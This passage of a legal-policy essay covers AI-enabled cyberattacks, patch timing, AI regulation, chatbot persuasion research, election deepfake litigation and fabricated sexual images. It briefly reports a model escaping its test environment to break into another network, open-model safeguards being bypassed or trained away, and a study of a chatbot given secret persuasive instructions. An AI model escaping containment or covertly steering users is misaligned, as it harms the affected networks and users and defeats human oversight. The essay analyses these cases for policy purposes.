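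An attacker can skip most of these steps and tolerate more mistakes. If his agent crashes a stranger's server, he can try another. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system could endanger patients. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

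### When a month's delay becomes expensive

A published fix can also help attackers, because it reveals what was wrong with the old version. People who haven't yet installed the fix are safe only until somebody works out how to exploit the flaw. Let *D* be the number of days between the publication of a fix and its installation, and *A* the number of days attackers need to turn it into an attack. Then

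days of exposure = *D* − *A*, or zero if *A* is larger.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install fixes because it tests them first. The delay does no harm if attackers need 40 days to exploit a flaw, but if they need only two, the company is exposed for 28 days. If each of those days carries a 0.5% chance of a break-in that costs $2 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a day, or about $280,000 per flaw.

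The company could spend an extra $100,000 to install the fix within a week. This would have wasted money when attackers needed 40 days. When they need two days, it reduces the exposure to five days and saves about $230,000. The extra spending is worthwhile once attackers need less than 20 days. Waiting a month, which was once reasonable, may therefore become careless as attackers get faster.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how cheap such attacks have become. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox's more than 200 million users could not have protected themselves by updating faster, because the update had not been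 released. Only the software maker can close the gap between publishing a fix and releasing it, by sending fixes out sooner or publishing the details later.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the experiment took place in an isolated setting and that the researchers could not repeat it with Google's Chrome. Lambert adds that a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page. The result is good evidence that the cost of one step has fallen, but it doesn't measure how many people will suffer.

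Installing updates faster also has risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. A law that only required everyone to install fixes within a day would make such accidents more common, so a better rule would also make the fixes safer to install.

### Duties on whoever makes the software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main responsibility on software makers. It covers most products that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. A manufacturer must not sell a product with known exploitable flaws, must test it regularly, and must provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Where feasible, it must offer security fixes separately from new features, so that customers can install the fixes without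 risking other changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties are the same whether an attacker uses an AI agent or types every command. The act also requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. That requirement can become stricter as attacks get faster, much as the negligence formula requires more precaution when the expected loss rises. But a company can't be sure how fast it must act until a regulator or court decides.

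Manufacturers must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product. While lawmakers were debating the act, dozens of security specialists objected that governments would accumulate a list of unrepaired flaws, which spies would want to steal. The concern is greater now because an attacker who obtained the list could exploit the flaws faster. The final text lets authorities delay sharing the details in some cases. This reduces the risk, but the first agency to receive the details still holds them.

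The act's coverage has gaps. It mostly exempts volunteers who give their software away, because they could not afford to comply, yet commercial products depend heavily on that software. A company that builds free code into its product is responsible for that code, so some companies may help the volunteers fix it. Most of the duties also don't apply to products already on the market, so old routers and cameras that aren't covered will stay in use for years.

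The timetable is also slow. The EU adopted the act in 2024, but its reporting duties apply from September 2026 and most of its other duties only from 11 December 2027.

### Duties on whoever makes the model

California, New York and the EU have placed duties on the developers of the strongest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply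 with the AI Act, lists cyber offence among four risks that signatories must assess and reduce.

A developer can be well placed to stop attacks because it can see what its customers do. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign by monitoring its own service, and then closed the accounts. Police in thirty places would have had trouble connecting the intrusions. But the group had already entered some of its targets before Anthropic closed the accounts, and a developer can monitor only the models that run on its own systems.

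SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the recent attacks. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The espionage campaign probably meets neither condition, partly because people made the main decisions. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still do little about ordinary criminals who use its model, though its own terms of service and the EU code may lead it to do more.

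The clause about oversight does address a problem that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen Hamilton, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network on its own. The act requires an intentional intrusion, so if nobody told the model to break in or expected it to, prosecutors may have no one to charge, much as Virginia's larceny law did not cover what Charles Lund did. A victim might sue the developer for negligence, but the economic loss rule could defeat a claim for purely financial damage. A duty that names AI has a clear purpose here, because only the people who build and run such models can contain them, and a rule about human intruders does not cover those people.

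### Letting defenders go first

Developers can also stage a model's release so that defenders get it first. Anthropic did this voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the programme grew to roughly 200 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

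A small hospital was unlikely to be among the participants, but it could benefit if Microsoft repaired software the hospital used. It would get less protection for a program that only its own contractor maintained. A company that chooses the participants also decides whose software gets attention first, and it has commercial reasons to favour its customers and partners. A public agency could make those choices with more accountability, though probably more slowly.

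*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Governments can also restrict closed models, and their orders can take effect quickly because the company controls every copy. SecureWorld reports that in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a public version of its model with added safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable both that version and the restricted one. Anthropic was offering newer versions by the autumn.

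### A lead of six or seven months

Nobody can switch off an open model that people have already downloaded. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

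Other measurements give a similar picture. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch's later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again. On general ability the gap looks shorter, at 93 days for the best open model on 3 December, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

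Lyptus Research found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, and that open models trailed closed ones by about the same period, according to The Decoder. If both figures hold, an open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. That difference matters to someone attacking a well-defended bank, but the attackers the NCSC observed were using old weaknesses and did not need the best model.

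A criminal who tries thousands of targets may prefer a cheap model that succeeds occasionally to an expensive one that succeeds more often. Running one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with an older closed model from Anthropic, about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek model completed less of the attack.

Developer duties could reduce one source of AI that the NCSC mentioned, illegally resold access, by making companies check who their customers are and watch for shared accounts. They would do nothing about the other, an open model running on the attacker's own computer. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that advances in open models mean the debate over access to Mythos no longer matters.

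That goes too far, because a delay is valuable if defenders use it. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, and in that time defenders found thousands of flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. But a flaw is as dangerous as before until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair, so the benefit depends on how often both happened. The delay would be worth little if the flaws were still unrepaired when open models caught up, so staged access is worth most when software makers are under pressure to act on what they learn.

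Legislators could try to apply developer duties to open models too. The EU already does so in principle, since the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those that pose systemic risk. But the California and New York laws have revenue thresholds that a capable smaller developer may not meet, and a foreign company with no local office may ignore all three regimes. Z.ai did show some caution without these laws. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, saying the model had become better at finding flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

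The safeguards that Z.ai added appear weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques did not work on Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models, and it explains that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A duty to add safeguards would therefore achieve much less for an open model than for a closed one. Only a duty not to release the model would be fully effective, but that would also take the model away from defenders who want to examine their code privately and cheaply.

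Hardware is a weaker point of control. GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen, so most people can't run it on a laptop and many would have to rent a server. A legislature could require the companies that rent out such servers to identify their customers. But state-backed groups can buy their own machines, criminals can use stolen accounts, and each new generation of small models can do more on ordinary computers.

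More secure software helps whichever model an attacker has. The EU's main duties on manufacturers take effect in December 2027. If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones, by then anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best closed models of about May 2027.

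## Political persuasion by chatbots

Persuading someone of a political opinion is normally legal, whereas breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. A volunteer does nothing wrong by winning over one voter or a thousand. In the United States, the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the amendment protects even some deliberate lies. General law restricts political persuasion only in limited cases, such as those involving fraud, defamation or voter intimidation. A legislature writing a new rule therefore usually has no existing offence to rely on and must first define the harm.

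In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot that makes dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes, because hardly anyone could check them all.

Warnings about political chatbots tend to combine three claims: that AI changes more minds per conversation than a person would, that each conversation costs less, and that AI reaches more people. The first claim has much better evidence than the last.

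### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of persuasive skill. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with a person or a chatbot that tried to change their mind. They typically chatted for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

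The researchers helped the human debaters, who included four world champions, by letting them choose the topics, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
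| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

In the last experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established, but the estimate that it was more than three times as effective is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

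Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People also hold some opinions, such as which candidate they support, more firmly than their views on policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation about the American presidential candidates moved support by nearly four points out of 100.

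### Facts and personal details

Fitting arguments to each voter, which many people expect to be how AI persuades, added little persuasive effect in two 2025 studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one.

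In phishing, by contrast, personal details nearly tripled the number of clicks, probably because a phishing email has to look as if it comes from someone who knows the target, while an argument about taxes only has to sound convincing. The political experiments also used fairly little information about each person. A model that had read years of someone's private messages might be more persuasive.

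In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So volume and speed can matter within a single conversation, as well as across millions of them.

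In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants could hardly tell which partners had told them more falsehoods.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to talk with somebody who would argue with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot that people use for other things covertly favors one political side.

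The researchers built their own chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

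The covert chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, though a broader three-question measure showed a small, barely statistically significant change.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument. This happened even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue related to jobs, money and AI.

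Even among people the covert argument reached, its estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users who were likely to get more of these remarks were no more persuaded.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with these cautious instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade, and could keep trying to persuade users for years.

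A small effect can matter if enough people experience it. If one company's chatbot had 50 million voters among its users and moved opinion by a full percentage point, half a million more of them would take the company's side on the issue. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect opinion to move less on more divisive questions.

### What it costs to change a vote

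Using a chatbot to talk to a voter is cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that running the model cost about five cents per conversation. At £140 an hour, the rate in the charity experiment, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £23.

Changing a vote costs much more than that, because a campaign first has to get the voter's attention. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on social media advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. With the cost of running the model, that was $3.68 each. If a conversation changes 5% of minds, the cost per persuaded voter is

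$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Other ways of recruiting people brought this down to $48. The researchers put the figure for online video advertisements at $100, assuming that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in real life that it has in an experiment where people have to watch it. That was the lowest estimate from the twelve experts they asked. At the median estimate, 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot. The researchers made no such reduction to the chatbot's effect.

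Newer models may lower the cost of persuading people by chatbot. In the 2025 experiments, AI was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven more recent models were more persuasive than advertisements. If a newer model changed twice as many minds, the cost per changed mind would fall from $74 to $37, whereas making the model free would save only the five cents spent on the model.

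The main obstacle to political persuasion by chatbots is getting people to talk to them. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections, and that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies, and if it persuades 5% of the people who reply, it gains 85 votes.

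Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and watching an AI-generated video is different from talking with a chatbot. A half-point shift would also be too small to detect in such results. Still, nobody has shown a large effect on a real election.

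Voters may also start these conversations themselves. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite.

### Telling people that they face a machine

A common proposal is to make chatbots identify themselves. California has required this of some bots since July 2019. Its law forbids using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content. The ban applies only when the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote, and clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law covers any largely automated account, whether or not it uses AI. But intent to deceive is hard to prove, and because the law applies to websites and apps,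 it may not cover campaigns' text messages.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of intent. Since 2 August 2026, developers of systems that interact with people have had to design them so users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. People who publish deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video made or altered by AI, must disclose that AI was used. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 also requires AI output to be marked in a machine-readable format.

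Such labels probably don't make AI less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about public policy on Americans, with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

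The result is similar in conversation. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. The experiment was large enough to make it unlikely that identifying itself as an AI reduced the chatbot's effect by more than about a fifth.

Disclosing that a chatbot is AI might even make it more persuasive. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may argue more when they care about the answer.

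Older results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label. But Chen and colleagues point out that people's judgements of a message's persuasiveness rarely match how much it changes opinions.

An AI label might have more effect before the conversation starts. The experiments measured its effect on people who had already agreed to take part, but a voter who learns that a text comes from a machine may not reply. Since campaigns struggle most to get replies, a label could reduce their influence more by discouraging replies than by changing how people weigh the arguments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

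Voters may also care more about who is behind a message than whether a machine wrote it. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to name their sponsor, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Naming the sponsor might not make the arguments less effective either. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them by 21 points.

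### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than disclosure. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act separately bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

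These conditions protect ordinary political argument, but they exclude most of what the experiments studied. A chatbot that openly makes 37 accurate claims in favour of a policy is persuading people, not manipulating them. If a third of the claims are false, the technique may be deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is hard to say what harm a voter suffers by changing her mind about basic income. The covert chatbot raises the same problem. A lie about the date of an election is an easier case because it can stop someone from voting, but many countries already punish such lies whatever tool the liar uses.

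The ban covers each system separately, so it also doesn't distinguish well between a chatbot that talks to a hundred people and one that talks to a hundred million. Volume could count towards the harm, but the act sets no threshold for it.

### Election deepfakes in American courts

American states have mostly passed laws about fabricated pictures and voices. The consumer group Public Citizen says about 30 states have laws against deceptive AI in elections, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

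California's AB 2839 prohibited realistic digital fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received one could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice to parody one of her campaign videos, challenged the law, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in preventing this, citing among other things the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means, and Mendez found that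 AB 2839 did not.

He objected that the law covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and that it covered content merely likely to do harm, while fraud and defamation law generally require actual harm. He added that California already had defamation, privacy and copyright law, and could have tried narrower measures, such as limiting the ban to false statements about when, where and how to vote, letting only the candidates sue, or paying for public education. A rule that names AI therefore faces an obstacle in American courts that it doesn't face in Europe. If a general law would address much of the harm, a judge can treat that as a reason to strike the specific rule down. Easterbrook recommended general law as good policy, but for political speech the Constitution comes close to requiring it.

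This reasoning is weakest on speed, because a defamation case takes months or years and a fake video can spread the night before an election. California's expert argued that such fakes spread too fast for the government to counter. Mendez preferred the other side's evidence that crowdsourced fact-checking already worked on a large scale, and put the burden on California to prove that it didn't.

The California law's exception for labeled parody did not save it either. The label had to say that somebody had manipulated the content, in letters so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez held that this forced people to say something they did not want to say, and remarked that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The AI Act is less strict about satire, since it requires disclosure only in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

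Earlier that month Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such fakes close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents challengers of the law, AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026.

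In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) explains. Minnesota's 2023 law is still in force. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend it mainly because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, not because the court had approved the law.

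Congress has considered a narrower approach. Federal law already forbids candidates and their agents from posing as a rival's campaign on a matter that damages the rival, and the Federal Election Commission said in 2024 that this rule is technology-neutral and covers AI. The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026, would name AI in the rule, extend it to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, and remove the damage requirement. Naming AI may add little, since the commission already reads the rule as covering it. The other two changes don't depend on AI, and removing the damage requirement would avoid the one-sidedness that Mendez criticized. A separate Senate bill would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates. OpenAI supports it (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*), but it is closer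 to California's law and would probably face similar objections.

None of these deepfake laws would affect the chatbots in the experiments, which argued in text and did not impersonate a candidate.

### Hidden instructions

The best case for a rule that names AI is that a company running a popular chatbot can push all of its users in the same direction with one hidden instruction. Rival canvassers argue for different sides, so their efforts partly cancel out. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A similar problem arises when many employers use one screening program.

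Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, since a chatbot can only persuade people through what it writes. An auditor could ask it the same questions every week and see whether its answers become more political. Auditing would be harder if the chatbot adapted to each user's history, because the auditor might get different answers from a voter. A legislature could require companies to give auditors access or to publish the political instructions they give their chatbots. But newspapers also choose which side to take, and American courts protect that choice. Under the reasoning in *Kohls*, courts could apply a strict test even to a duty to publish the instructions, because it would compel speech.

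Developers can also limit falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory about as readily as they could lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and the recent model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it.

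This instruction would not stop a chatbot from arguing for one side with well-chosen facts. A propagandist could also avoid it by using an open model. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second program choose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of a leading commercial model of the time.

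## Fabricated sexual images

A fabricated sexual picture can harm the woman in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so a label gives her little protection. A fake political video, by contrast, does its damage by deceiving people. Legislatures have passed new rules about fabricated sexual pictures for two reasons that people often confuse: the pictures have become cheap to make, and many older laws were written with real photographs in mind and did not cover fakes.

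If a skilled forger in 1998 could lawfully publish one fake sexual picture he had made by hand, the law had a gap in its wording that a legislature could have closed without mentioning AI. If publishing it was already a crime and the legislature still wants a new rule, the reason must be how many people can now make such pictures, or how easily.

### One photograph and an app

Faking a convincing nude picture used to take hours. Molly Kelly, whose husband's best friend had made such pictures of her, told Minnesota legislators in February 2026 that a twelve-year-old could now do it to a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". Another victim of the same man testified that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for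 a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes this testimony. It is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and many of its figures come second-hand from campaigners.

The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when xAI let people on the social network X edit pictures with its chatbot Grok in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. A forger who needed two hours for each image would take about 3,000 years of full-time work to make that many.

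That estimate counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes. Many of the pictures would therefore fall outside laws that cover only images of bare intimate parts or a sexual act, even though the women in them had not agreed to them. X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January. A few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but reporters could still get some of these edits. The company could remove most people's access within days because every request passed through its own system.

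Counts of abuse images of children need even more care. The Minnesota brief cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, up to June 2025. The center later said that most of its AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data collected to train its models, so those reports show little about how many new images people made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts view the material themselves, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. That count is a better measure of the trend, although it includes only videos that analysts found or somebody reported.

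Kapoor and colleagues had already judged that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of this harm. The offender doesn't need a bank account to receive money or a long conversation with the victim, so once the image is easy to make, little else limits him.

### Laws written for real photographs

In 2015, Britain's Parliament made it a crime to share a private sexual photograph of someone in order to distress them. The law expressly excluded pictures that were private or sexual only because somebody had altered them. A man who put his former girlfriend's face on another woman's body was therefore not guilty under it, whatever software he used. Parliament closed this gap in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers pictures that appear to show a person in an intimate state. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create such a picture of an adult without consent,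 or to ask someone else to. Both offences apply whether or not the picture was made with AI.

Parliament had acted much earlier on images of children. In 1994 it extended the law on indecent photographs to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images, made by computer or otherwise, that look like photographs. Parliament did not have to amend that definition to cover AI. In October 2024 a court sentenced Hugh Nelson, from Bolton, to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images and selling them. The technology-neutral wording has lasted thirty years, though the police may still be unable to keep up with the number of images.

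Minnesota's law had a different gap. Since 2023 the state had punished people for sharing fabricated sexual images, but not for making them. A man who made pictures of 80 women and kept them to himself had apparently committed no crime. The same gap existed for the forger of 1998, but legislators had less reason to worry about it when few people could make one convincing picture, let alone hundreds.

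### What the Supreme Court said about virtual children

American law on child sexual abuse images developed around photographs and films. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect such images, largely because making them requires abusing a child and each copy prolongs the injury. In 1996 Congress also banned images that merely "appear to be" of a minor, including those made entirely by computer.

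The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that it prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". He also worried that it would cover films in which adult actors play teenagers. The government had argued that virtual images encourage abusers, and that prosecutors might be unable to prove that a picture showed a real child. Kennedy replied that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

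The reasoning is much weaker for a picture altered from a photograph of a real child. A girl whose classmates share a fake sexual picture of her is a victim, even though no one touched her to make it. Another part of the 1996 law covers altered pictures, and the Court did not rule on it because nobody had challenged it. Kennedy remarked that these pictures affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to the images the Court had allowed states to ban.

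Lower courts have mostly agreed. In one case, a lawyer, Dean Boland, bought stock photographs of two girls and altered them to show in court how hard it is to tell real images from fake ones. The girls sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award. Two years later the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, was more cautious. It did not treat altered pictures as wholly unprotected speech, because no child had been abused in making them, but it upheld a conviction because protecting the child was a compelling reason.

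*Ashcroft* still matters when the child pictured doesn't exist. Congress responded to it in 2003 with a law against obscene images of child abuse, real or not, and the Constitution has never protected obscenity. But the Court held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that 1969 decision to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-generated images, but let charges of making and distributing them proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

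Two of the facts behind *Ashcroft* have also changed. First, an image generator may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than a thousand such images in a widely used training collection. Whether this makes the children in those photographs victims of each new picture is unsettled, and it would be hard to trace any one picture to them. Second, investigators now have to work out whether the child in a picture exists and needs rescuing, and each convincing fake takes up some of their time. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in 2002 but wrote that the answer might differ if technology ever made it impossible to enforce the law against real abuse images. That argument depends on the number of fakes, and the Court has not yet considered it with current evidence.

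### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

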